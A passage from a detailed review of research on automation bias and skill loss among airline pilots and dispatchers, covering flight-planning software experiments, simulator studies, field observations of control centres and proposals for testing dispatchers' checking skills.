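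The gap between the sketching and automatic groups is 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 points in favour of the automatic version to 60 points against it. The experiment is therefore consistent with either a very large harmful effect or no effect. The researchers would have needed about 32 pilots in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 10% and 40%.

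By December 1991, Smith and McCoy had results for nine pilots in the on-request group, none of whom had chosen the eastern route, but the 1994 paper reports that three out of ten chose it. The tenth pilot can account for only one of those choices, so either the researchers reclassified at least two of the first nine or one of the counts is wrong. The 1994 paper does not mention a change.

On the 1994 figures, letting people ask for a suggestion was nearly as risky as showing them one automatically, so an airline would reduce the risk only slightly by having the software wait until someone asked. That change would avoid the problem altogether on the earlier figures, where only automatic suggestions caused it.

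### Why the researchers rejected "overreliance"

Layton and colleagues called "overreliance" too shallow an explanation for Case 3, and their data on exploration support them. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five sketchers and three pilots in the on-request group. At least three of the four pilots in the automatic group who accepted the poor suggestion must therefore have examined an alternative in detail, rather than trusting the computer without looking for anything better.

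Several pilots in the automatic group noted the computer's suggested eastern route, then planned a western route themselves or had the computer find one, and checked it for turbulence. The display showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, so they rejected the western route. Seeing no other plausible option, they went back to the eastern one without considering what would happen if the storms on either side of it grew.

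Psychologists call the first part of this strategy *elimination by aspects*, which means discarding an option because it fails on one criterion instead of weighing all its advantages and disadvantages. It was particularly misleading here because the computer had selected the eastern route for its lack of forecast turbulence, so that route would always look best when compared on that criterion. The route's weakness was the uncertainty of the forecast, which did not appear in the numbers.

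Dispatchers could easily make the same mistake. A plan chosen by software to minimise fuel will usually need less fuel than any alternative the dispatcher tries. For Flight 482, a dispatcher might compare Providence with Albany, see that Albany needs 1,500 pounds more, and feel that this confirms the computer's choice, when it shows only that Providence is closer.

The behaviour still fits a broad definition of automation bias, because the pilots let the suggestion replace some of their own judgement. They needed a reason to apply the same doubts to the suggested route as to their own. Telling them to consider alternatives would have done little good, since nearly all of them already did.

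After seeing which routes the pilots chose, Layton and colleagues based this explanation on what the pilots had said while thinking aloud. They did not test it in a separate experiment, and other explanations are possible. Every pilot took the cases in the same order, so those in the automatic group had received two good suggestions before the poor one, which may have made some of them more willing to trust it.

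Keeping people involved in the task did not prevent all errors. The sketcher who chose the eastern route did so without any suggestion from the computer, picking one point at a time. He chose a first point to the east because it was further from a storm, and he never compared the whole eastern route with the western one. In the debriefing, he said that the western route was clearly better. Other pilots planned the first part of the flight using the forecast display when they should have used the current weather, apparently without realising which one was on the screen.

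A computer's suggestion matters less when there are few sensible routes to find, as in Case 4. The flight was from Albuquerque to New Orleans, with a single storm near Dallas. The northern route saved about 2% in fuel and three minutes over the southern one, but the storm was drifting north-east. Seven pilots in the automatic group chose the northern route, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pilots mostly disagreed about whether the saving justified the risk.

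### The dispatchers

Pilots help to replan flights in the air, but dispatchers do it for many flights every day, so one might expect them to resist a poor suggestion better. Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. They wanted to know when computer suggestions improved or harmed dispatchers' planning, how they changed dispatchers' thinking, and how well dispatchers recognised that a flight needed a new plan. The original design called for ten dispatchers per version, so 27 would mean about nine for each.

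Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, then considered the 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots together. *Brittleness* is the tendency of software to fail in situations its designers did not foresee. The usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision, but Smith et al. conclude that the software can weaken that safeguard. A computer recommendation made early in a person's work on the problem could significantly affect how that person assessed the situation and judged the alternatives.

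This is the most direct experimental evidence on whether dispatchers are vulnerable to computer advice. It does not establish that they are as vulnerable as pilots, because one group could account for most of the combined result. The publications also do not independently confirm each other. The 1994 article, the NASA manuscript and a 1992 conference paper by Layton, Smith and colleagues, *An empirical evaluation of computer-based tools to aid in enroute flight planning*, all draw on the same 30 pilots, who also make up just over half of the 1997 sample.

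According to a later statement about this research, users were 31% more likely to choose a very poor plan. This figure is probably a difference in percentage points, perhaps with the dispatchers included, because it is close to the 30-point difference in the pilot data. It cannot be a relative increase in the pilot data, where the risk quadrupled from one in ten to four in ten. If 10% of people choose a poor plan unaided, a relative increase of 31% would raise the figure to about 13%, whereas an increase of 31 points would raise it to 41%.

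### Later work

In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder wanted to learn whether the flight-planning results held in another field. Their software, also called Weasel, proposes courses of action that an enemy might take, and they designed an evaluation to see whether a poor proposal would mislead military planners. According to their summary of the 1997 findings, the Test Bed improved people's average performance at finding fuel-efficient routes but occasionally made some people's decisions worse. The harm appeared smaller when people explored the problem before seeing the computer's answer.

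That suggests a simple change to dispatch software, which could withhold its choice of alternate until the dispatcher has entered one. This would take extra time on every flight, however, and a hurried dispatcher might enter any nearby airport just to see the computer's answer. Smith, McCoy and Layton also proposed showing several computed options at once or having the computer criticise a person's plan, but they did not test either idea.

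Showing several options would probably have helped in Case 3. If the computer had displayed its best eastern route beside its best western one, pilots would have had to find a reason to choose one over the other. But Layton and colleagues warned that people might fixate on the displayed options and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them were poor.

NASA researchers later studied software that recommends diversions and explains its reasoning to the person in charge. Brandt, Lachter and colleagues had participants follow flights from a ground station with and without such features, and they preferred having them. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming* (2017) reports a simulation of a dispatcher's flight following in which the features reduced workload, but participants took longer to send new flight plans to the aircraft. They may have checked the recommendations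 more carefully or just had more to read. The study measured workload and where participants looked, so it cannot show whether they would have caught a poor recommendation. *Human Automation Teaming* describes a project in which 12 airline pilots used similar features to decide on diversions in a cockpit simulator.

Philip Smith, one of the Test Bed's designers, has continued to write about the problem. *Personal favorites from our work at OSU* lists his 2018 chapter on making brittle technologies useful and his 2020 paper with Baumann on the unintended effects of automation on its users.

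### What the old software has in common with the new

Experiments run on a Macintosh in the early 1990s may seem a poor guide to current dispatch tools. In 1994, Layton and colleagues thought that fully automating en-route planning would remain infeasible for the foreseeable future, because software could not reason well about uncertain events or weigh safety against cost. Software can now plan with a set of forecasts, as it did in the Boeing experiments, and a system that did this for storms could detect that a gap might close.

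However, most commercial flight planning systems still treat a single wind forecast as certain, which is the same flaw that led to the Case 3 suggestion. Some also present their advice in a similar way. According to Aerospace America, Flyways, a current route-recommendation tool, offers dispatchers possible routes and prompts them for a reason when they dismiss one. Explaining a rejection takes a little effort, so busy dispatchers could be slightly more inclined to accept the route.

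A computer of any age can mislead people in the way the suggestion misled pilots if its software presents its choice first, optimises something people then use to compare routes, and leaves out something important. The software that proposes Providence for Flight 482 does all three.

The percentages are much less likely to carry over to dispatchers today. One suggestion in four was poor in the experiment, far more than an airline would tolerate. The pilots were new to the software and had only one flight to plan. Dispatchers may have received thousands of sound suggestions, have many other flights to handle, and could be out of practice at building a route without help. These differences would tend to make them accept a poor suggestion more often. But they know their own routes, and a captain reviews what they send.

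Whether an automatic suggestion is worth having also depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose, taking the pilots' results at face value, that 40% of people planning by hand choose a route that burns 3% more fuel. On a flight like Flight 482, the extra fuel is 540 pounds, so a good suggestion saves an average of 216 pounds. A poor suggestion leads an extra 30% of people to accept a risky route.

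| Share of suggestions that are poor | Fuel saved for each extra risky choice |
|---|---|
| 1 in 4, as in the experiment | About 2,200 pounds |
| 1 in 50 | About 35,000 pounds |
| 1 in 500 | About 360,000 pounds |

If fuel costs 40 cents a pound, the saving for each extra risky choice is under $900 in the first row, about $14,000 in the second and about $144,000 in the third. Flying into a severe thunderstorm could easily cost more than $14,000 in damage and injuries, but many risky plans end harmlessly because the crew sees the storm on radar and turns away. The calculation also assumes that people spot poor suggestions equally well as these become rarer. If they get worse, as the monitoring experiments suggest, the savings in the last two rows are overestimates.

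## Tests of skill after long use of automation

A dispatcher needs to know roughly what a good route or fuel figure looks like to reject a bad one. In skill tests, researchers take the software away from people who have relied on it for a while and measure what they can still do. They have tested students and airline pilots this way, but none of the studies below tested working dispatchers.

Hand skills, such as scanning instruments and moving the controls, seem to last longer than thinking skills, such as working out fuel, keeping track of position and diagnosing a fault. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) traces the distinction to a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to proficiency and tested them after four months without flying. Their hand skills had mostly survived, but their thinking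 skills had deteriorated significantly. Automation played no part in this decline.

### Planning flights by hand

In *Cognitive skill degradation*, a master's thesis at Iowa State University, Volz (2018) began by asking which planning skills were likely to fade. She interviewed six pilots, most of them professionals or flight instructors, and then had them plan a short flight from Ames, Iowa, to Minneapolis while thinking aloud. They used a map, weather reports and an E6-B, a circular slide rule for calculating wind, time and fuel.

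The pilots said they let software do the exact sums but compared the answer with their own rough estimate. They said novices might enter a wrong number and not notice that the result was off. Volz predicted that calculation and estimation were the skills most likely to decay, but she had not yet tested anyone after a gap in practice.

Her experiment used students who had never planned a flight. Of the 59 who started, 46 completed all five sessions, held two weeks apart. Each session had six questions on headings, speeds, distances, times and fuel. For example, if an aircraft burns 7.5 gallons an hour and the trip takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, how much fuel does it use? (The answer is 25 gallons.)

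Everyone used the slide rule in the first and last sessions. In the three sessions between, one group kept using it, a second used a tablet version in two sessions, and a third used the tablet in all three.

| Practice in the middle sessions | Correct, first session | Correct, last session | Minutes taken, last session | Effort rating, last session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide rule | 73% | 50% | 6.8 | 2.6 |
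| Alternating | 75% | 47% | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| Tablet | 78% | 37% | 10.1 | 5.7 |

One passage in the thesis gives the tablet group's first score as 95%, but the thesis's tables and reported drop both fit 78%. *An Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Information Automation* (Volz, Yang and colleagues, 2016) describes the same experiment, so the two works count as one piece of evidence.

In the last session, the slide-rule group scored 13 percentage points higher than the tablet group, which is less than one extra correct answer out of six. The difference was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 points in favour of the tablet group to 33 points in favour of the slide-rule group. Volz had between 12 and 18 students in each group and would have needed about 80 to detect a true difference of 13 points reliably.

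The groups did differ significantly in how far their scores fell. Among students who finished, the tablet group lost 40 points and the slide-rule group lost 20. However, the tablet group had started 7 points higher, which accounts for about a third of the difference between those losses. The slide-rule group used the slide rule every time and still lost most of its 20 points by the second session. Volz had trained everyone until they made no mistakes on a practice test, but two weeks later they had forgotten a good deal. The experiment therefore tested a newly learned skill rather than one used for years.

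Alternation did little to preserve accuracy. Among students who finished, the alternating group's accuracy fell from 83% to 47%, nearly as large a drop as the tablet group's. Alternation did keep the work from feeling harder. The alternating group rated its effort at 3.9 in both the first and last sessions, while the tablet group's rating rose from 4.2 to 5.7.

In the last session, the tablet group also took about 50% longer than the slide-rule group. The differences in time and effort between these two groups are better established than the difference in accuracy. They could matter in a control centre too, because a dispatcher who has to rebuild plans by hand during a system failure still has other flights in the air.

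The longer students had gone without planning by hand, the lower they scored on their second attempt: 53% after two weeks, 45% after four and 37% after eight. This looks like ordinary forgetting, but to find out whether the tablet made a difference, Volz would have needed a fourth group that did no planning at all for eight weeks. If that group had also scored 37%, the tablet would have been harmless but useless as practice, whereas a score of 25% would have meant that using the tablet preserved some skill.

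Students using the tablet got 90% to 97% of the answers right, far more than any group did by hand after the first session. An airline that took planning software away to maintain its dispatchers' skills would lose a lot of accuracy.

The experiment also did not test the skill that matters most for checking software, which is judging whether a computer's answer is plausible. Volz had the students calculate answers, so her results provide little evidence about how well they could estimate.

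### Airline pilots without their automation

Casner and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation.

The pilots could still fly by hand. On 16 approaches without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to steer, they made one full deviation from the runway centreline signal and two from the descent path. They quickly recognised these deviations and broke off the landing. They controlled speed less consistently in the climb after an abandoned landing. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases, compared with 2 of 32 in the other.

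The 16 pilots did much worse without the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and moves the route on from one point to the next. They had to navigate by radio beacons, which they had all learned to do in training but no longer practised. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. Nearly all could tune the equipment and reach the beacon, but seven missed or misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, six did not fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

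Four pilots read an altitude from the chart and said it aloud, but did not descend to it. A dispatcher might similarly note a new weight without changing the fuel plan.

Casner and colleagues also gave the pilots faulty instruments and secretly disabled the warnings that would have identified the fault. In 47 of 48 cases, the pilot said that something was wrong, but many then had trouble dealing with the fault. Five of the 16 did not compare the faulty altimeter with the working ones, and 12 followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 triggered the stall warning, half of them at least four times. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings at their airline did no better than the others.

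Every couple of minutes, except during the instrument failures, a researcher asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. With only 16 pilots, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills if they use the time automation frees up to follow the flight closely. This is plausible, and an airline could act on it cheaply. But weaker navigators may find it harder to stay engaged, or mind-wandering may have caused errors on the day without any loss of skill.

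The study has no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that still navigated by beacon. Attributing the errors to skill loss assumes that the pilots once did better. That is likely, since they had trained on the task, but the size of the loss is unknown. The conditions were also harder than normal because most of the pilots had never flown to the airport and the copilot could not offer advice.

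### Short-haul and long-haul pilots

Long-haul pilots make few landings, so they get little practice at flying an approach by hand. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The researchers chose nearly all the pilots at random, because volunteers for such tests tend to be good at hand flying. The autopilot failed near the end of a simulated flight to Munich, and the pilots had to land without it.

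Seven of the captains (26%) and two of the first officers (7%) strayed further from the approach path than licensing tests allow. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time. Average error over the whole approach is much stronger evidence of a difference. The captains' average error was more than twice that of the first officers, both sideways and vertically.

The captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, compared with 16.6 for the first officers. They were also 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft. The captains' latest simulator training had focused on decision-making, while the first officers had practised flying by hand. Any of these could have contributed to the difference.

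In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann separated rank from type of flying by testing 126 randomly selected pilots, including captains and first officers from both short-haul and long-haul fleets. Fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy, with long-haul pilots doing worse. Recent practice mattered more than total experience or years since flight school. Rank is therefore a less likely explanation for the earlier result.

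The comparison of long-haul and short-haul pilots in *Flying the Needles* does not show that automation was responsible for the difference in skill. Long-haul pilots would land less often than short-haul pilots even if they flew the whole cruise by hand. The paper's subtitle, "Flight Deck Automation Erodes Fine-Motor Flying Skills Among Airline Pilots", is therefore stronger than the comparison supports.

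That subtitle also seems to contradict Casner and colleagues, who found that the long-haul pilots they tested kept their hand skills. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the different limits the researchers set. Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as off the approach path only when the needle reached the end of its scale, whereas Haslbeck and colleagues used the stricter licensing limit. Hand skills can become less precise and still be good enough for most landings.

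### Pilots who had stopped flying

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a Honeywell report for the FAA, is the most recent of these studies and the one whose tasks are closest to dispatch. In the study, 24 airline pilots flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Eight were current, eight had not flown for 6 to 12 months, and eight had not flown for 12 to 24 months.

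The pilots began by reviewing a flight release. Later, dispatch sent them a message that the weather at Los Angeles had fallen below landing limits, and air traffic control told them to expect a 55-minute hold. According to the release, they had an hour of extra fuel on top of a 45-minute reserve, and they had to decide whether to wait or divert to San Francisco. A dispatcher following the flight would have to work through the same decision.

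Lubold and colleagues analysed what the 24 pilots did and how they explained it. Skills in collecting information, combining it and estimating appeared more likely to fade than skills in predicting, planning and communicating. The pilots who had been away longest used the first three skills slightly less often. But half of the pilots had trouble entering and checking the holding pattern, regardless of how long they had been away, and differences in planning and prediction had no clear connection with time away.

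The pilots' knowledge of the automation itself faded most, such as how the flight management computer and autopilot work together. They had therefore lost some of their ability to use automation, whereas the worry about dispatchers is that they lose the skills that automation replaces. The result is more relevant to a dispatcher returning from a year's leave, for whom ICAO recommends requalification.

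The pilots who had stopped flying were also older, averaging about 60 to 65 depending on the group, while the current pilots averaged 48 on one aircraft type and 58 on the other. With only four pilots per group on each type, the researchers could not separate the effect of age from the effect of time away. Eleven pilots returned five months later for a second test, but none was flying for an airline by then, so the researchers could not tell how much scores would change on a second attempt without time away.

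For the retest, the researchers changed a climb problem so that pilots could not answer from memory. The original climb was 4,000 feet in two minutes, and the new one was 6,000 feet in three. Both require 2,000 feet a minute, but the report gives the second answer as 1,666 because it treats the 6,000 feet as 5,000. Such errors are easy to make and look reasonable, and dispatchers have to catch them in fuel plans.

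### Why these comparisons do not isolate automation

To measure what automation does to a skill, a researcher needs four scores. Two come from people who use the automation, before and after. The other two come from similar people who do not use it, over the same period. The effect is then

(after − before, with automation) − (after − before, without it).

Subtracting the second change removes whatever would have happened anyway, such as ageing or learning from the first test.

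Casner and colleagues tested only people who had used automation, and only after they had used it. Haslbeck's two studies tested each group once, so they cannot show whether the groups were ever equal. Lubold and colleagues' retest has scores from before and after, but no comparison group. Volz tested two groups before and after, but her participants were students, the study lasted nine weeks, and the groups differed in how recently they had practised as well as in which tool they had used.

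Researchers can feasibly follow the same people for years. Scientific American's *Gray Skies* reports a study that tested 118 noncommercial pilots in a simulator over three years. The study found that experience could offset some effects of age, which is another reason not to attribute the captains' results to age alone.

A similar study of dispatchers would have other problems. Volz lost 22% of her students in nine weeks, and over several years dispatchers would leave, change desks and receive new software. It would be even harder to find dispatchers who do not use planning software, because hardly any large airline could operate without it. In a more realistic study, all the dispatchers would use the software, but some would be randomly assigned to build a plan by hand every month. This would measure the value of practice rather than the harm of automation, but an airline could act on the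 result.

### What dispatchers might lose

Dispatchers rely almost entirely on thinking skills, which pilots retained less well than hand skills, so the pilot studies are a reason for concern. But dispatchers still use some of these skills dozens of times a shift, unlike the 747 pilots who never navigated by beacon, so some dispatch skills are probably at much greater risk than others.

Estimating fuel is the skill closest to what Volz tested. A dispatcher who remembers that Flight 482 burns about 5,000 pounds an hour can multiply by 3.6 hours to estimate that it needs about 18,000 pounds to reach Boston. A plan showing 15,000 would look wrong. This skill could well fade, because the software does the calculation for every flight. However, familiarity with a route may preserve a sense of what is normal even in someone who can no longer do the calculation. None of these studies tested this.

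Even dispatchers who can still estimate fuel well in their heads will catch only large errors. The weak tailwind on Flight 482 adds 1,200 pounds to the fuel burn, which is less than 7% of the fuel for the trip, and few people's mental arithmetic is that precise.

Combining weather reports with other information is similar to the skills that faded slightly in the pilots who had stopped flying. Working dispatchers read forecasts all day, so this skill should last better than fuel calculation. The exception is when the software chooses the alternate airport and the dispatcher only approves it. A dispatcher who has approved Providence as the alternate for a few years may be slower to consider the fog.

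It is harder to judge from the pilot studies whether dispatchers would notice an implausible plan. Casner's pilots nearly always noticed a faulty instrument, but they were steering by it, and in two of the three failures other cockpit instruments contradicted it. The figures in a fuel plan based on an outdated weight agree with each other, so dispatchers would probably notice fewer faults than the pilots did. Dispatchers are more likely to resemble the pilots in how they respond after noticing a fault. A dispatcher with three other flights waiting may find a fuel figure slightly odd and still release the plan without checking the weight.

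Skill loss also requires having once had the skill. ICAO's wording allows dispatchers to be licensed without ever building a plan by hand, and those dispatchers would have to learn how from the beginning.

### A direct test

An airline could test its own dispatchers without much equipment. They would work alone on realistic cases in three parts:

1. They build a fuel plan from tables of winds and fuel burn, and the researchers record the error in pounds and the time taken.
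2. They choose an alternate from raw forecasts and airport notices before seeing the software's choice, and experienced dispatchers who do not know whose answers they are reading mark the reasoning.
3. They review 40 finished plans, eight of which contain seeded faults, meaning errors that the researchers have inserted deliberately.

The researchers would also have to count false alarms in the third part, since a dispatcher who rejected every plan would find all eight faults. Some of the faults should conflict with other information on the screen, and some, like an outdated weight, should not.

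Dispatchers should know in advance that some of the plans are wrong, so that the test measures their skill at finding faults when they are looking for them. Adding the same faults to a simulated shift without warning would show whether they check for faults at all, which is closer to complacency. A dispatcher who passes the first test and fails the second needs a different remedy from one who fails both.

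Suppose dispatchers who practise by hand find 80% of the faults and the others find 65% (invented figures). If individuals vary somewhat, a study would need about 30 dispatchers in each group to detect the difference reliably. The large American airline that Huang and colleagues visited could supply that many, but a small airline would have to pool results with other airlines. The researchers should test everyone before the monthly practice begins and again each year with new cases.

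Asking dispatchers to rate their own skill would be cheaper than testing them but much less reliable. Haslbeck and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Gillen in which pilots rated their own flying more highly than their simulator results justified. Lubold and colleagues also found gaps between what pilots thought they had done and what they had done. Dispatchers have less chance than pilots to notice that they have overestimated their skill. A pilot who flies a poor approach can see the error on the instruments, but a dispatcher who has forgotten how to plan fuel by hand may not find out until the software fails.

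## Field studies, surveys and incident reports

Dispatchers have to interrupt fuel planning to answer the phone, a condition laboratory experiments seldom reproduce. Researchers have observed dispatchers at work, surveyed pilots about how they keep checking, and collected the reports dispatchers file when something goes wrong. None of them inserted faults and counted how many the staff found, so they learned more about working conditions than about how well people check.

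### Interruptions

For *Contextual Inquiry of a 50 Aircraft Regional Airline Systems Operation Center*, Feigh (2007) spent 35 hours over four days in November 2006 with the shift managers, dispatchers and maintenance planners of an airline based in the western United States. During that time, the staff dealt with a lightning strike, an aircraft damaged by a ground vehicle, an unruly passenger and an internet failure that also cut off text messages to aircraft. They treated most of these events as routine, but at times they became absorbed in one problem and dropped smaller tasks or passed them to someone else.

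The worst disruption began when a passenger plugged an appliance into a socket in the terminal. This overloaded a circuit and shut down the server for the gate printers during a busy departure period. Several aircraft could not legally leave without their paperwork. The shift manager, the customer service manager and a dispatcher worked on the problem until another dispatcher called in sick and the shift manager had to deal with that instead. Feigh does not report how many flights each of the five dispatchers had, or who watched the flights of the dispatcher helping with the printers.

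Huang and colleagues watched six dispatchers for two hours each at a much larger airline. The dispatchers had no scheduled breaks and ate at their desks. On a bad day, a dispatcher might take a hundred calls, which would be about one every five and a half minutes if they were spread evenly over a nine-hour shift. At that rate, a dispatcher would be interrupted two or three times while working on a flight plan that takes 15 minutes, and could lose their place each time.

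Dispatchers at this airline gave priority to flights in the air and to problems they could fix quickly. These priorities are sensible, but a full check of a plan that looks fine meets neither, so it is easy to postpone. The airline tried to even out the work by scoring each flight on six factors, including weather, trip length and time of day. It also kept one or two desks free to take flights from overloaded colleagues. International desks had about eight flights each, but a single plan could take three hours, so the number of flights alone would have been a misleading measure of workload.

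### How dispatchers learn of a problem

At the airline Feigh studied, people often learned of a problem because someone told them. The shift manager and the customer service manager received more calls than they made, and the shift manager also learned a good deal by overhearing people at the nearest desks. Pilots' free-text messages came out of an old dot matrix printer that sat among the dispatchers. Feigh noted that its distinctive noise alerted them to messages they might otherwise have overlooked. Replacing the printer with a quiet window on a screen would remove this useful alarm, possibly without the airline realising it.

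Huang and colleagues saw a more deliberate design, in which an alert kept reappearing until the dispatcher confirmed it. This makes an alert hard to forget, but a dispatcher on a phone call can confirm it just to clear the screen.

*Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System* (Smith, Billings and colleagues, 1999) describes a case in which information arrived too late. A Boeing 727 was flying from Dallas to Miami while a line of thunderstorms moved down Florida. The dispatcher recommended a route along the east coast, ahead of the storms, and the captain and the first air traffic controller agreed. The next controller refused because of heavy traffic and sent the aircraft back to the west coast.

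The dispatcher had about 30 other flights, believed this one was settled, and did not notice the change. The captain did not call until the storms had closed Miami and the aircraft was circling, low on fuel. By then, every usable alternate was either stormy or on the far side of the weather. The crew flew through the storms in very heavy turbulence and landed at Miami with no serious injuries on board.

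Calling this automation complacency would be unfair, because the dispatcher was not relying on an alert. The weather was developing as forecast, so the dispatcher had no reason to reopen a flight that seemed safe. The case therefore fits Moray and Inagaki's objection.

An alert for major route changes would probably have caught the problem. Smith and colleagues considered one, but warned that dispatchers might come to depend on it and that its designers could not anticipate every situation. They were particularly concerned about a crew's failure to act. If a crew stays on its planned route towards a storm, the software has no route change to detect.

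### Working around the software

Feigh saw people doing a lot of work that the software could have done. Dispatchers often had five to seven tasks to complete for a flight, and had to open and close a separate window for each. Shift managers typed maintenance checks into the schedule by hand because nobody had shown them how to import the checks from a text file, which the program could apparently do. The maintenance software often gave the wrong due date for repairs because it started counting from a different point than the FAA did.

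These people had little reason to overtrust their software. Recent upgrades had made some routine tasks take longer, and staff doubted that the IT department could support anything new. Feigh recommended automating much of the typing to save time and prevent copying errors. A manager at the software supplier Jeppesen had arranged her visit, which was mainly about efficiency, so she did not test whether the typing also helped people remember the schedule.

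At the airline Huang and colleagues studied, dispatchers still preferred the old messaging system a few months after a new one became available. Familiarity can therefore matter more than how modern a tool is. During such a change, messages may be split between the two systems. Jansen lists a similar problem, programs that do not connect with each other, among the things that could go wrong.

The dispatchers whom Munro and Mogford observed also made up for information their software lacked. One repeatedly had to recalculate fuel at the last minute for a regular flight. He asked airport staff why and learned that a commuter flight landed shortly before departure, and that gate agents were letting its passengers board until the door closed. He worked out the average extra weight and began including it in his initial calculation. Others kept track of which captains usually asked for more fuel.

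Munro and Mogford also found that dispatchers with less time per flight added more fuel. One told them, "The more flights you give me to work, the more conservative I become." On Flight 482, an extra 1,000 pounds would turn the Providence plan's 700-pound shortfall at Albany into a surplus of nearly 300, protecting the flight even if the dispatcher hadn't thought of the fog.

These dispatchers check less when they are busy, but they know it and carry extra fuel to compensate, so their behaviour is not simply complacency. A researcher who recorded only which pages they opened could not distinguish them from dispatchers who trusted the software completely. The extra fuel gives limited protection because it does not help with a closed runway or a missing alert.

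### Counting errors on real shifts

Iran Air had trained observers record dispatchers' errors during normal work, a method adapted from audits in which observers ride in the cockpit. The airline promised not to punish anyone for what the observers saw. Khoshkhoo (2017), in *Adaptation of Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) to Dispatch Operations (DOSA)*, reports 36 observations of 10 to 12 hours each in a control centre with 28 dispatchers.

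The observers recorded 152 errors, an average of 4.2 per shift.

| Type of error | Share of shifts with at least one |
|---|---|
| Radio communication | 44% |
| Flight monitoring | 33% |
| Briefing at shift change | 33% |
| Analysis of airport and airspace notices | 22% |

Dispatchers mismanaged 47% of all the errors, but only 22% led to another error or reduced a flight's safety margin.

The figure for flight monitoring comes closer than any laboratory result to measuring how often real dispatchers fail to watch their flights. However, Khoshkhoo does not define a monitoring error, which could mean ignoring a flight for ten minutes or for two hours. The paper also does not report how many flights each dispatcher had or whether software also monitored them, so readers cannot use the result to distinguish complacency from overload. Observers blamed pressure from the airline's operations for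 30% of the outside difficulties that dispatchers faced.

The sample may be smaller than 36 shifts. Every count that can be worked out from the paper's tables is a multiple of four, including the 12 shifts with a monitoring error and the 24 monitoring errors. This would be very unlikely with 36 separate observations. Nine shifts with 38 errors would give the same averages and percentages. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of shifts with a monitoring error is about 19% to 51% if the count is 12 out of 36, and about 7% to 70% if it is three out of nine.

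Iran Air had also advertised the audit with banners and posters, and people tend to be more careful when they know someone is watching, so errors could well be more common on ordinary shifts. An observer beside the desk would also have trouble spotting an outdated weight or a poor choice of alternate, since a dispatcher making such an error appears to be working normally.

### Studies of disrupted schedules

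Other researchers have studied the controllers who repair the schedule after a disruption. In *Using Simulations to Investigate decision-making in Airline Operations*, Bruce and Gray studied 52 controllers at five control centres in the Asia-Pacific region. They combined interviews and observation with simulated disruptions, during which the controllers thought aloud. In *Airline Disruption Management*, Bertelli Fogaça, Henriqson and colleagues (2022) studied a control centre at a major South American airline. They note that much of the earlier research describes controllers as relying mainly on experience to handle disruptions.

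In *Assessing the Structure of Non-Routine Decision Processes in Airline Operations Control*, Richters, Schraagen and Heerkens (2015) gave professionals an unfamiliar simulated disruption. To the researchers' surprise, those who made good decisions tended to turn the disruption into a problem they already knew how to solve and apply familiar rules, instead of reasoning from first principles.

This is encouraging for a problem like fog at Boston, which an experienced dispatcher will recognise. It is less encouraging for a frozen weather feed, which the dispatcher will mistake for a quiet evening. The researchers also supplied the disruption in these simulations, so the results show how well people respond to a problem they know about, not whether they would have noticed it.

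### Does opaque software put dispatchers out of the loop?

*In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) argues that planning software has already put airline dispatchers out of the loop. Immanuel Barshi, a NASA researcher who studies how pilots and controllers work, uses three terms for a person's relationship to a machine. Someone in the loop controls the machine directly, while someone on the loop supervises it and must be ready to step in. Someone out of the loop has no control, or no feedback about what the machine is doing. Barshi places dispatchers in this last group because they increasingly rely on neural networks that produce flight plans from winds, weights, crew hours, passenger connections and many other variables, a process he calls "mostly opaque to the dispatcher".

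Barshi's conclusion is an expert's judgement in a magazine article mainly about pilots and air traffic controllers, and he gives no data on dispatchers. It also seems too strong for the United States, where a dispatcher can reject a plan and must agree to its release. "On the loop" describes that job better. Software also doesn't have to be a neural network to be opaque, since dispatchers cannot retrace Euler and colleagues' rule-based route search either.

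Barshi argues more persuasively that a supervisor has to know what the machine should be doing at each stage, and that the machine has to make it obvious when something is wrong. Supervision is difficult when a flight plan arrives complete, with no sign of which inputs were uncertain. Dispatchers at the airline Feigh studied had to click through each step of a plan, which was tedious but showed them the weather, weights and fuel one at a time.

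*Southwest Airlines upgrades flight planning and flight management* (Paine, 2025) describes software that creates the whole flight plan, chooses the alternate airport and performs suitability checks that dispatchers used to do. Paine, who manages technology for the airline's control centre, writes that dispatchers watch 40 to 50 flights at a time and that the airline wants them to be alerted when something happens instead of "staring at each puck" on the screen.

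That is more than twice the 15 to 20 flights that dispatchers in Huang and colleagues' study had in the air, although Paine's figure may include flights that have not yet left. The airline's policy is therefore that dispatchers do not look at every flight, but Paine does not report how many problems the alerts miss.

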